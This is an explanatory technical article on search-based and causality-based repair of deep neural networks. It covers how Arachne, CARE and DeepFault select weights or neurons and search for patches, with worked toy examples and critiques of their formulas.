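# Search-based and causality-based repair of deep neural networks

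## What does it mean to repair a trained neural network?

Neural network repair means correcting particular mistakes in a trained network. The methods described here change only a small number of the network's internal values. They come from software engineering, where researchers had spent a decade automating the repair of ordinary programs before they turned to networks. Two of the best-known tools are Arachne, which a group at KAIST in South Korea presented in 2019, and CARE, which picks the neurons to change by estimating their causal effect on the misbehaviour. Both use heuristics to search for better values and check them on examples, without proving anything about other inputs, whereas formal repair uses constraint solving or proof to guarantee a stated property.

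### A small classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result, called the neuron's activation, is an input to the next layer. A deep neural network has several such layers between input and output.

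Consider a toy network that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. It receives two measurements between 0 and 1: *r*, how much of the sign is red, and *c*, how close its outline is to a circle. Its middle layer has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2r − c)

h₂ = max(0, 2c − r)

The output layer computes a score for each label, and the higher score wins:

stop = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

speed = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂

The network has eight weights. Real networks also add a constant to each sum. A sign with r = 0.9 and c = 0.2 gives h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 0, so the network labels it a stop sign.

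In a real network, training sets these weights from labelled examples using a loss function, which is large when the network does badly on an example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the right label's probability. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and training repeatedly uses it to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

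Suppose a faded stop sign has r = 0.5 and c = 0.6. Then h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.7, so the network labels it a speed limit. The loss is 0.85, and its derivative with respect to the weight from h₁ to the stop score is −0.23. A slight increase in that weight therefore lowers the loss by about 0.23 times the increase.

### The repair problem

The faded stop sign is a negative input, meaning an input the network handles incorrectly. Positive inputs are those it already handles correctly. The repair problem is to find new values for a few weights, called a patch, so that the network handles the negative inputs correctly and still handles the positive ones correctly.

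In the toy network one weight is enough to fix the faded sign. Raising the weight from h₁ to the stop score from 1 to 2 has these effects on six signs:

| Sign | r | c | True label | Stop and speed scores before | Stop and speed scores after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | stop | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.7 | repaired |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | stop | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.0 | still wrong |
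| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | stop | 1.6, 0 | 3.2, 0 | still right |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | speed | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | still right |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | speed | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 | still right |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | speed | 0.5, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.8 | broken |

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), which introduced Arachne, measures patches with two fractions. The repair rate is the fraction of negative inputs that the patch corrects, here 1/2, or 50%. The break rate is the fraction of positive inputs that the network gets wrong after the patch, here 1/4, or 25%. Accuracy is four out of six both before and after the patch, so accuracy alone would not show that anything had changed.

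The two rates have different denominators, and in practice the difference is large. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right. A patch that repairs a fifth of the 1,000 errors gains 200 images, but if it breaks only 2.5% of the correct ones, it loses 225. Papers also differ in how they calculate the break rate. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) divides breakages by all test inputs, which would lower the toy's break rate from 25% to 17%.

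How strictly the positive inputs must "stay correct" is a choice. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, report that some industrial users want overall accuracy not to fall, while others want every correctly classified input to stay correct. The toy patch meets the first demand but not the second. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues applied the stricter standard, counting an attempt as successful only if it corrected at least one negative input and broke none of the positive inputs in the sample.

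### Why not retrain?

The obvious way to fix a network that misreads a faded sign is to train it on more faded signs, but someone has to collect and label those images, and data preparation is already a major bottleneck in applied machine learning. Sometimes the original data are unavailable. *PRUNE* (2025) cites cases where the network comes from a third party or the training data are private, and adds that retraining is random and can be very expensive.

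Even when the data is available, retraining may not fix the error. Retraining lowers the average loss over many examples, and a network can improve on average while still misreading the one sign that mattered. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2022) make this point central to their case in *Arachne*, the later and longer version of the same work. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) repeats it as the reason research moved towards editing weights directly.

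Repair also has side effects. In their 2019 experiments, Sohn and colleagues took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and targeted its most frequent error, cats labelled as dogs. They gave Arachne and a simple form of retraining the same five misclassified cats and 200 correctly classified images. Over 30 repetitions, retraining corrected 549 test images on average and broke 452, while Arachne corrected 106 and broke 98. Retraining gained far more accuracy, but it also changed results for classes unrelated to the targeted error. It broke about 89 images of horses and 80 of cars, compared with about five and one for Arachne. More than half of the images that Arachne broke were dogs, as one would expect from a patch that moves the boundary between cats and dogs.

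This comparison is weak, as its designers concede, because their retraining was deliberately simple and they had stopped the network's original training early, which left room for general improvement. You et al. ran a broader test of 16 methods on five image datasets. On average, methods that retrain or adjust the whole model raised accuracy by 0.17% in relative terms, while those that edit chosen neurons lowered it by 1.01%. The whole-model methods also corrected more errors. So the case for changing only a few weights has to be that the data are missing, the correction is urgent, or one kind of error is much worse than the rest.

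Sohn and colleagues use such cases to argue for repair. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is more dangerous than a mistake about parking, and a developer may want to reduce a gender bias in face classification even if overall accuracy falls somewhat. They do not offer Arachne as a way to raise general accuracy, and they do not expect it to help a network whose architecture is wrong for the task. In 2019 they also described a patch as a stopgap until proper retraining is possible. They reasoned that Arachne, which brings in no additional training data, shifts the network's priorities without teaching it anything new. The same happened in the toy network, where favouring the stop label corrected the output for sign 1 but made the output for sign 6 wrong.

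### The pattern borrowed from program repair

Arachne's two-step design comes from automated program repair, in particular GenProg, a tool that corrects C programs. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues explained the method in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), using a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, but then loops forever, so this input is the negative test case. The positive test case is 1071 and 1029, for which the program correctly prints 21 and stops.

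The positive test is needed because the negative test alone is too easy to satisfy. For example, a program that prints its second number and exits passes the negative test on 0 and 55, but it fails the positive test by printing 1029 instead of 21.

GenProg first localises the fault by recording which lines run during each test. It favours changes to lines that run only in the failing test, which in the example are the two lines inside the branch that runs when the first number is zero. It then generates variants of the program by deleting, swapping or inserting statements, using only statements already in the program for insertions. It runs each variant on all the tests, and variants that pass more tests are more likely to survive into the next round. In the example, GenProg stops the loop by inserting a copy of the program's own exit command in the correct branch. Finally, it removes changes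 that contribute nothing.

This procedure is called generate-and-validate repair. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, defines a repair as a patch that makes the program pass a set of tests. This standard is modest, because the patch may still mishandle behavior the tests don't cover.

In outline, the pattern carries over easily to networks. Negative and positive inputs replace the tests, weights replace the statements, and a patch becomes a list of real numbers. Search is in one respect easier than in code. GenProg's fitness function, which scores candidates, counts only the tests passed, so a variant that almost passes a test gets no credit for it. A network's loss falls gradually as a wrong answer approaches the right one, and Sohn and colleagues use it to give partial credit. Localisation is harder because most weights play some part in most outputs, whereas a statement either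 runs during a test or doesn't. Recording which weights were used would therefore narrow the search very little, so Arachne ranks weights by how much they are involved, using measures based on gradients and activations.

### Does a misclassifying network contain a fault?

"Localisation" suggests that there is something to locate, as there was in the C program, where a programmer left out an exit command and one can point to the line. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary. An error is a programmer's mistake, a fault is the resulting defect in the software, and a failure occurs when the defect prevents the software from doing its job in use.

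A network that misreads a sign has clearly failed, but it is less clear whether a fault caused the failure. Morovati and colleagues point out that a wrong classification need not indicate a bug, because no statistical model can guarantee complete accuracy. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same distinction between failures and bugs. Sohn and colleagues contrast the faults in code, which people commit, with the misbehaviour of networks, which emerges from training and which everyone expects to some degree. They use the word "fault" for convenience and leave the philosophical question open. The later version of *Arachne* also leaves it open, but accepts that people do commit some faults in networks, such as a wrong choice of layer.

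The toy network gives a reason to doubt that the question of which weight is at fault always has an answer. Doubling the weight from h₁ to the stop score, from 1 to 2, corrected the label of the faded sign. Halving the weight from h₂ to the speed score, from 1 to 0.5, corrects it as well. The two patched networks agree on the label of every possible sign, since 2h₁ exceeds h₂ exactly when h₁ exceeds half of h₂. The loss is more sensitive to the second weight (a slope of 0.40 against 0.23), but that does not show that either value was a mistake.

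A more modest reading of fault localisation avoids the difficulty by treating it as the selection of weights where a change is likely to help. Sohn and colleagues often write in this way. On this reading, a good choice of weights is one that leads to a good patch, but nobody can check the choice against a known true location unless the experimenters planted the fault themselves.

Some defects in deep learning can be traced to specific lines of the training program, the code that defines the network, prepares the data and runs the training. Morovati et al. reproduce one from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A developer had built a classifier for several classes but used binary cross-entropy, a loss function designed for yes-or-no decisions. The program ran without crashing but performed badly, and the developer could not find out why. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim,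 Humbatova et al., 2025) lists 16 types of such bugs, including a wrong learning rate and a missing layer. Fixing them requires editing the program and training the network again. You et al. therefore distinguish "program repair", which changes source code, from "model repair", which changes the trained model.

Even here, the bug's location is less definite than the line number suggests. Kim and colleagues took 22 buggy training programs with known fixes and searched for other changes that worked at least as well as those fixes. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each bug planted by researchers and 28 for each real bug, but none for four of the programs.

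It also makes sense to repair the training program before repairing the weights. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) observes that methods for testing a trained network tacitly assume that the program that trained it was free of bugs. Weight repair makes the same assumption. If the loss function was wrong, patching the weights may correct the few reported errors, but the bug remains in the training program and will affect the next network it trains.

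## How does Arachne decide which weights to change?

Arachne repairs a network that gives wrong outputs for some inputs, called negative inputs. Before it can search for new weight values, it has to narrow thousands or millions of weights down to a handful. It gives each weight two scores. Gradient loss is the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, which measures how much a small change to the weight would alter the loss. Forward impact estimates how strongly the weight influences the network's output. Arachne keeps the weights that no other weight exceeds on both scores, a set known as the Pareto front. The 2019 and 2022 versions both select weights this way, but they compute the scores differently and consider weights from different parts of the network.

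### The 2019 version

In 2019 Sohn and colleagues considered only the weights that lead into the output layer, to keep the search small. Their classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images in ten classes, has 256 neurons just before the ten output scores, which leaves 2,560 weights to consider. With this restriction, a patch can change how the output layer combines features from earlier layers, but not the features themselves.

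Arachne computes the gradient loss of each of these weights on the negative inputs and ranks the weights by it. It keeps the top 20 for every negative input, so five misclassified images leave 100 candidates. For each candidate, it computes the forward impact, which in this version is the weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it comes from. It then selects the candidates on the Pareto front of gradient loss and forward impact.

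The faded stop sign from the toy network can serve as the negative input. Its activations are h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.7, and the network gives the correct label, stop, a probability of 0.43. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative for an output-layer weight is the activation of the neuron it comes from times the error of the label it leads to. The error is the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct, so here it is −0.57 for stop and 0.57 for speed.

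| Weight | Value | Gradient loss | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to stop | 1 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| h₂ to stop | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| h₁ to speed | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| h₂ to speed | 1 | 0.40 | 0.7 |

Arachne would select only the weight from h₂ to the speed score. One other weight has the same gradient loss but no forward impact, so the usual rule for ties leaves it off the Pareto front. Halving the selected weight is one of the two repairs already found for the faded sign. The other repair changes the weight from h₁ to the stop score. Arachne would never try it, because that weight is lower than the selected one on both gradient loss and forward impact.

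The weight from h₂ to the stop score shows why Arachne uses a second score in addition to gradient loss. The weight is 0, so it contributed nothing to the mistake, yet its gradient loss is as high as any in the network. Gradient loss depends on what changing the weight would do, regardless of how much the weight contributed to the mistake.

### The 2022 version

The journal version scores the weights of every layer and drops the preliminary cut by gradient loss. Sohn and colleagues call the new method bidirectional localisation, because it combines a forward and a backward pass through the network. Gradient loss stays as it was, but forward impact needs a new formula, since a weight deep inside the network reaches the output only through the neurons that follow it:

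forward impact = (o·w / S) × g

Here *w* is the weight and *o* is the average activation of the neuron it comes from. *S* is the sum of activation times weight over all the weights that enter the same next neuron, so the fraction is the weight's share of that neuron's input. The last factor, *g*, is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the next neuron's activation. The formula includes *g* because a weight may supply most of the input to a neuron that has almost no effect on the output.

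The other change brings in the positive inputs. Arachne draws a random sample of them, as many as there are negative inputs, and computes both scores a second time on the sample. It then combines each pair of results:

combined score = score on negative inputs / (1 + score on positive inputs)

The division serves the same purpose as GenProg's preference for lines that only the failing test runs. It should lower the score of a weight that matters to everything the network does. NeuRecoverLite, a repair tool that Nakagawa and colleagues describe, is designed to do the same without a division. It computes a forward and a backward score on failed data and another pair on passed data, then looks for weights that affect the failed data but not the passed data. Its forward score is still the plain product of activation and weight from 2019.

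### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for five weights, A to E, from different places in a network. Weight C has a value of 0.9 and starts at a neuron whose average activation on the negative inputs is 2.0, so it contributes 1.8 to the next neuron. All the weights entering that neuron contribute 3.0 in total, so C's share is 0.6. If the derivative *g* is 1.5, C's forward impact is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90. On the positive inputs, the first neuron's average activation is only 0.4, so C contributes 0.36 out of 2.7, and its forward impact with the same *g* is 0.20. The combined score is 0.90 / (1 + 0.20) = 0.75.

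| Weight | Gradient loss: negative, positive | Combined | Forward impact: negative, positive | Combined | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25 | no |
| B | 2.4, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.44, 0.10 | 0.40 | yes |
| C | 1.2, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.75 | yes |
| D | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.40 | no |
| E | 1.8, 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.66, 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |

After the division, B has the highest gradient loss and C the highest forward impact. E is second on both scores and stays because no single weight beats it on both. D is dropped because C and E each beat it on both scores. A has the largest gradient loss on the negative inputs, but its loss on the positive inputs is nearly as large, and after the division B and E beat it on both scores. The search would then change B, C and E and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

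In experiments by Sohn and colleagues in 2022, choosing weights by forward impact as well as gradient loss reduced the damage to the network's correct predictions. They ran Arachne on a random tenth of a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors, once with the full method and once with the same number of weights chosen by gradient loss alone. Gradient loss alone repaired more of the chosen errors, 13.6% against 10.8%, but it caused a net loss of 103 correct test images, compared with 14 for the full method. They suspect that gradient loss picks some weights with little forward impact, which the search must then change drastically, with side effects on other inputs. On Fashion-MNIST the benefit was small, with a net loss of 20 images for gradient loss alone and 17 for the full method.

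### Why the list is so short

In those experiments, the front contained an average of 11.6 weights for CIFAR-10, 7.6 for Fashion-MNIST and 14.3 for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The 2022 Fashion-MNIST network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and 79,400 weights, so Arachne selected about one in ten thousand of them.

A Pareto front of two scores is short even when the scores are random, so the shortness of this list does not show that it is precise. Suppose that each of *n* weights gets two independent random numbers, and that the weights are sorted by the first number, highest first. A weight is on the front only if its second number is higher than those of all the weights before it. For the weight in place *k*, the chance of that is 1/*k*. The expected length of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which grows like the natural logarithm of *n*. Ilienko and Jin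 (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the general rule for *d* scores, (log *n*)^(*d*−1) / (*d*−1)!, which reduces to log *n* when *d* is 2.

For 79,400 weights, random scores would give a front of about 12 members, more than Arachne's 7.6. The 2019 version came even closer to the random figure. With five negative inputs it had 100 candidates, for which random scores would give a front of about 5.2, and Sohn and colleagues reported average fronts of 4.2 to 5.6. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) later applied Arachne to one block of a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, with 4.7 million weights to choose from. The front had 11 members on average, while random scores would give about 16.

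Arachne's two scores are related because both grow with the activation of the neuron where the weight starts, and this tends to shorten the Pareto front. Arachne also often selects the same weights when the errors are similar. Sohn and colleagues ran the 2019 version 30 times on cats labelled as dogs, using five images each time. It selected an average of 5.4 weights per run, but only 86 different weights overall out of a possible 163. With five errors of mixed kinds, the count rose to 145 out of 168. They take the overlap as a sign that localisation works for a single type of error. The overlap shows that similar images lead to similar choices, but any fixed formula would produce this result if similar images activate the same neurons.

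Because the size of the Pareto front grows only logarithmically, the number of weights Arachne selects hardly increases with the size of the network, and the user doesn't set it. Ishimoto and colleagues suspect that the front is too limited for substantial repairs in a transformer. For comparison, they built ArachneW, a variant that averages the two scores and selects as many of the top weights as the user asks for.

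### Where the scores mislead

Sohn and colleagues add one to the denominator of the combined score only to avoid dividing by zero. But when the positive scores are much smaller than one, the denominator stays close to one and they barely affect the combined score. Dividing every gradient in the worked example by 100, for instance, gives weight A a score of 0.030 / 1.020, or 0.0294, and B a score of 0.024 / 1.002, or 0.0240. A ranks first again because it has the highest gradient loss of the five weights, although it matters nearly as much to the positive inputs as before.

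The size of the gradients can depend on whether the program sums the loss over the inputs or averages it. With 277 negative inputs, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the two conventions differ by a factor of 277. Forward impacts can also be small. In a neuron with 512 inputs, the shares add up to 1, so the average share is about 0.002. Where both scores are this small, Arachne ranks the weights almost entirely by their scores on the negative inputs. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with a tiny constant would restore the comparison with the positive inputs, but a weight with almost no effect on the negative inputs and none on the positive ones would then get a very large score.

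Gradient loss is a poor guide to which weights matter for the positive inputs. When the network gives the right label a probability of 99.9%, the error term in the derivative is only 0.001, so the gradient loss is close to zero even for weights that the answer depends on. Arachne therefore relies mostly on forward impact to protect correct behaviour.

Forward impact can be inflated when the contributions to the sum *S* nearly cancel. If two weights contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron, the sum is 0.1, so their "shares" are 50 and −49, and the first weight gets a huge forward impact. Arachne cannot discard such a weight later, because the weight with the highest forward impact is always on the front, however small its gradient loss. The preliminary cut in the 2019 version would have removed it if its gradient loss was negligible.

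The same fraction appears in layer-wise relevance propagation, which explains a classification by passing credit back from the output to the pixels, and the problem is well known there. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* notes that the scores have no upper bound when the sum is small. It proposes adding a constant to the sum, with the same sign as the sum. A constant of 0.5 would reduce the share of 50 to about 8. The paper also proposes treating positive and negative contributions separately so that they cannot cancel. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* adds that the unmodified rule amounts to multiplying gradients by inputs, and that it gives poor explanations because gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

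Even without cancellation, a share does not reflect how active the neuron is. A weight that supplies all of an activation of 0.01 has a share of 1. If *g* is 2, its forward impact is 2, but removing it would change the output by only about 0.02. With the same *g*, a weight that supplies half of an activation of 10 has a forward impact of 1, but removing it would change the output by about 10. The plain product used in 2019 does not have this defect.

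The published procedure also takes the absolute value of the gradient but not of the forward impact. A weight that strongly suppresses the right label can therefore get a negative score and fall to the bottom of the ranking, even though the suppression may have caused the error. A forward impact of −1 on the positive inputs would also cause the division by zero again. Taking absolute values throughout avoids both problems.

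A more basic reason not to equate a large gradient with responsibility is that the gradient depends on how the weights are scaled. In the toy network, if we multiply both weights that enter h₁ by 10 and divide both weights that leave it by 10, the network computes the same scores for every possible sign. For the faded sign, h₁ rises from 0.4 to 4, the weight from h₁ to the stop score falls from 1 to 0.1, and the stop score is still 0.4. But the gradient loss of the weight from h₁ to the stop score rises from 0.23 to 2.3, and the weight joins the front. Arachne can therefore select different weights to repair in two networks that behave identically, so its ranking can't be read as a diagnosis.

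### DeepFault's ranking of neurons

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) stays closer to program debugging. It ranks whole neurons by how often they are active when the network fails. For each neuron in the hidden layers, those between input and output, DeepFault counts how often the neuron is active and how often it is inactive, separately for inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. It puts these counts into formulas that debuggers use to rank program statements, and selects the *k* neurons with the highest scores.

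The tool offers three formulas. Tarantula divides the share of failures in which the neuron is active by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of successes. Ochiai divides the number of failures in which it is active by the square root of two numbers multiplied together, the total failures and the total times the neuron was active. D\* takes that same number of failures to the third power and divides it by the number of cases that do not fit the suspicion, namely successes with the neuron active and failures with it inactive. Consider a test with 10 failures and 90 successes:

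| Neuron | Active in failures | Active in successes | Tarantula | Ochiai | D\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| Y | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

Tarantula ranks Y first, because Y is hardly ever active when the network is right. The other two rank X first, because it accounts for more of the failures. Eniser and colleagues found a similar disagreement in one CIFAR-10 network, where D\* placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early layers, whereas Tarantula did not. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* later found that Ochiai and Barinel, another debugging formula, often flag the same neurons, while Tarantula flags a different set, particularly in convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

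Eniser and colleagues tested their rankings by slightly altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of the flagged neurons, not by repairing a network. On one CIFAR-10 network, with ten neurons flagged, accuracy on the altered images was 20% for Tarantula and 16% for Ochiai, compared with 79% for neurons chosen at random. D\* did no better than chance there, at 90%. They conclude that the neurons flagged by the better formulas are insufficiently trained, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that raising these neurons' activations makes the network misclassify images. A neuron can have this effect without having caused any of the original errors.

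DeepFault is also coarser than Arachne for repair, because it ranks neurons without identifying which of a neuron's many weights to change. It needs a fair number of failures too, because with a single negative input, every active neuron has the same failure count and only the successes can distinguish them. Arachne can distinguish weights using one image because it uses the size of the activations.

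DeepFault records only whether a neuron is active, and the user has to choose the activation threshold. In the toy network, with the two misread signs as failures and the other four as successes, both neurons are active in both failures and in three of the four successes at a threshold of 0, so their scores are equal under every formula. At a threshold of 0.5, h₁ is active in neither failure and h₂ is active in both, so h₂ becomes the only suspect. The rescaling of h₁ that changed Arachne's front would not affect the counts at a threshold of 0, but at that threshold DeepFault cannot rank one neuron above the other.

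## How do particle swarm and differential evolution find new weights?

After choosing which weights to change, Arachne and CARE search for new values by testing a group of candidate patches. They run the network with each patch on the repair data and compute a score called the fitness. They then make new candidates from the better ones and repeat. CARE and the 2019 version of Arachne use particle swarm optimisation (PSO), in which candidates move towards the best points that they and the whole swarm have found. The 2022 version of Arachne uses differential evolution (DE), which makes new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones.

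### Why search without gradients?

A repair should correct many negative inputs and break few positive ones. Both are counts, and counts change in steps. In the toy network, raising the weight from h₁ to the stop score has these effects on the two misread signs and the four correctly read ones:

| Value of the weight | Negative inputs corrected | Positive inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) to 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
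| 1.6 to 1.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.75 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 | 1 | 2 |
| above 10 | 2 | 2 |

A slight change from the original value in either direction alters neither count. The derivative of both counts is therefore zero there, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to move. PSO and DE need only the score of each candidate, so they can jump across ranges where the counts stay constant.

Training avoids this problem by following the loss, which has a useful slope, and a repair tool could do the same for its selected weights. Sohn and colleagues included such a method in their 2022 comparisons, with all other weights frozen. But the loss is only a stand-in for the counts, and it can fall without changing any predicted label. A search can also use measures that have no convenient derivative, such as the share of people whose predicted income changes when only their recorded gender does.

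The published reasons for choosing these algorithms are more general. Sohn and colleagues chose PSO in 2019 because a patch is a list of real numbers and PSO has a good record on such problems. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CARE, adds that genetic algorithms handle complexity less efficiently and that random-sampling methods can be slow or biased. Sohn and colleagues credit DE with speed and accuracy on continuous problems, but none of their 2022 research questions compares it with PSO, which they had used before.

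### The fitness functions

All three tools reduce the repair problem to one number, and the formula decides how much damage a correction may cause. The 2019 version of Arachne maximises

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (L_pos + 1)

Here *N_patched* is the number of negative inputs that the candidate corrects, and *N_intact* is the number of positive inputs that stay correct. *L_neg* and *L_pos* are the losses on the two sets, which reflect improvements too small to change a label.

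With 200 positive inputs and between one and five negative ones, the positive half of this formula dominates the score. Suppose there is one negative input with a loss of 1, and the average loss on the positive inputs is 0.05. The original network scores 1/2 + 201/1.05, or 191.9. Now suppose a patch corrects the negative input, lowers its loss to 0.3 and keeps all 200 positive inputs correct, but raises their average loss to 0.06. The patched network scores 2/1.3 + 201/1.06, or 191.2, which is lower than the original even though it classifies every input correctly.

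The 2022 version removes that defect by ignoring the loss of any input the network gets right. Each input receives a score:

score = 1 if the label is correct, otherwise 1 / (loss + 1)

fitness = sum of scores on positive inputs + α × (sum of scores on negative inputs)

Sohn and colleagues explain that the search could otherwise keep lowering the loss on images that are already classified correctly and neglect the misclassified ones. The constant α sets how much more a negative input counts than a positive one. Its default of 10 comes from earlier work on program repair.

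At that setting, the search can accept a patch that breaks many more inputs than it corrects. Correcting a negative input whose loss was 1 raises its score from 0.5 to 1, which adds 5 points to the fitness. Breaking a positive input so that its loss becomes 1 subtracts only 0.5 points. A patch that breaks nine positive inputs to correct one negative input therefore raises the fitness by 0.5 points, although the network now gets eight more inputs wrong. If the patch breaks ten, the fitness is unchanged, and DE can still accept it because DE accepts ties.

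How many breakages one correction outweighs depends on the losses. When a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the right label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Breaking a positive input therefore lowers the score by 0.41 to 1 point, and correcting a negative input raises it by 4.1 to 10. One correction always outweighs four breakages and can outweigh as many as 24. The search can even accept breakages without correcting anything. Lowering the loss of one negative input from 3 to 1 adds 2.5 points while its label stays wrong. That gain outweighs the drop from four positive inputs broken with a loss of 1 each.

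Whether this is reasonable depends on which inputs break, but the formula counts all positive inputs equally. Nine new mistakes about speed limits count the same as nine about parking. Sohn and colleagues lowered α to 2 for a gender classifier and to 1 for a classifier of airline tweets, after trying different values. They suspect that a large α is more likely to cause overfitting when there are only two or three labels.

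CARE minimises its fitness, so lower is better:

fitness = (1 − α) × UB + α × (1 − accuracy)

*UB*, short for undesirable behaviour, measures how often the network violates the property the user wants. For a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give an attacker's chosen label, it is the share of triggered inputs that get that label. Here α has nearly the opposite meaning, because a larger value protects existing behaviour. At α = 0.1, reducing misbehaviour by one percentage point counts as much as nine points of accuracy. At α = 0.8, it counts as much as a quarter of a point. Sun and colleagues chose a value from 0.1 to 0.8 for each network after looking at how the results varied with α. They leave the choice to the user in practice and name an automatic method as future work.

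CARE's formula also measures damage only by overall accuracy, so it does not penalize a patch that corrects as many inputs as it breaks. After the search, a separate check rejects the patch if accuracy has dropped by more than 3%, and the user then has to try a larger α.

### How a particle moves

PSO began as a simulation of bird flocks looking for corn. *Particle swarm optimization* (Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell, 2007) traces it to work by Kennedy and Eberhart in 1995. In network repair, each particle is a candidate patch, and its position is the list of values it proposes for the selected weights. Each particle also stores its velocity, which is the change it made in its last step, and the best position it has visited.

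In CARE, each step uses these two rules:

v ← 0.8·v + r₁·(p − x) + r₂·(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here *x* is the particle's position, *v* its velocity, *p* its own best position and *g* the best position any particle has found. The inertia factor, 0.8, preserves most of the previous movement. The strengths of the two pulls, *r₁* and *r₂*, are random numbers between 0 and 0.41, redrawn at each step.

This example uses two of the toy network's weights, the one from h₁ to the stop score and the one from h₂ to the speed score. Both were originally 1. The positions and random numbers below are invented.

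| | h₁ to stop | h₂ to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current position | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Current velocity | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Particle's own best | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Swarm's best | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Random pulls r₁, r₂ | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| New velocity | 0.17 | −0.16 |
| New position | 1.37 | 0.74 |

For the weight from h₁, the new velocity is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.17. At the new position, the faded stop sign gets a stop score of 0.55 and a speed score of 0.52, so the patch corrects it. The patch also breaks sign 6, whose stop score is now 0.69 against 0.59 for speed. No pair of positive values for these two weights can correct the faded sign without breaking sign 6, because the correction requires the weight from h₁ to be more than 1.75 times the other, and sign 6 breaks once it reaches 1.6 times.

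The example draws separate random numbers for each weight, as the standard algorithm does. Sun and colleagues describe *r* as a single random number, which could mean that all the weights share it. In their review, *Particle Swarm Optimization for Single Objective Continuous Space Problems*, Bonyadi and Michalewicz note that Clerc listed this sharing as a common programming error in a 2006 book, while other researchers treat it as a separate variant of the algorithm.

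For their settings, Sun and colleagues cite a general recommendation in the survey by Poli and colleagues. CARE's 20 particles are within the range of 20 to 50 that the survey describes as common. But the survey's standard values are an inertia of about 0.73 and pulls of up to about 1.5. CARE's pulls toward good positions are little more than a quarter as strong, though its particles will still settle down.

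CARE also has a larger space to search than Arachne, because it adjusts the weights of whole neurons. Its running example selects 13 neurons, so if each had 50 weights, the swarm would have to choose 650 values, compared with about a dozen in Arachne. Poli and colleagues mention some evidence that larger swarms do better when there are more values to choose, so 20 particles may be too few. When Sun and colleagues let the swarm adjust every weight in a network, it failed to converge on any of their tasks within the time CARE normally takes.

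### The constriction formula in the 2019 Arachne

Arachne's 2019 version uses 100 particles and a slightly different rule:

v ← χ·(v + r₁·(p − x) + r₂·(g − x))

χ = 2 / (φ − 2 + √(φ² − 4φ))

The multiplier χ, known as the constriction factor, keeps the velocities from growing out of control. In the standard version that Poli and colleagues describe, *r₁* ranges from 0 to φ₁, *r₂* ranges from 0 to φ₂, and φ = φ₁ + φ₂. Usually φ₁ and φ₂ are both 2.05, so φ is 4.1. This gives χ ≈ 0.73, so *r₁* and *r₂* are each at most about 1.5 after being multiplied by χ.

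Sohn and colleagues instead set φ = φ₁ = φ₂ = 4.1. The formula still gives χ ≈ 0.73, but each pull can reach 2.99, twice the standard strength. To be consistent with two pulls of 4.1, the formula would need to use their sum, 8.2, which gives χ ≈ 0.17.

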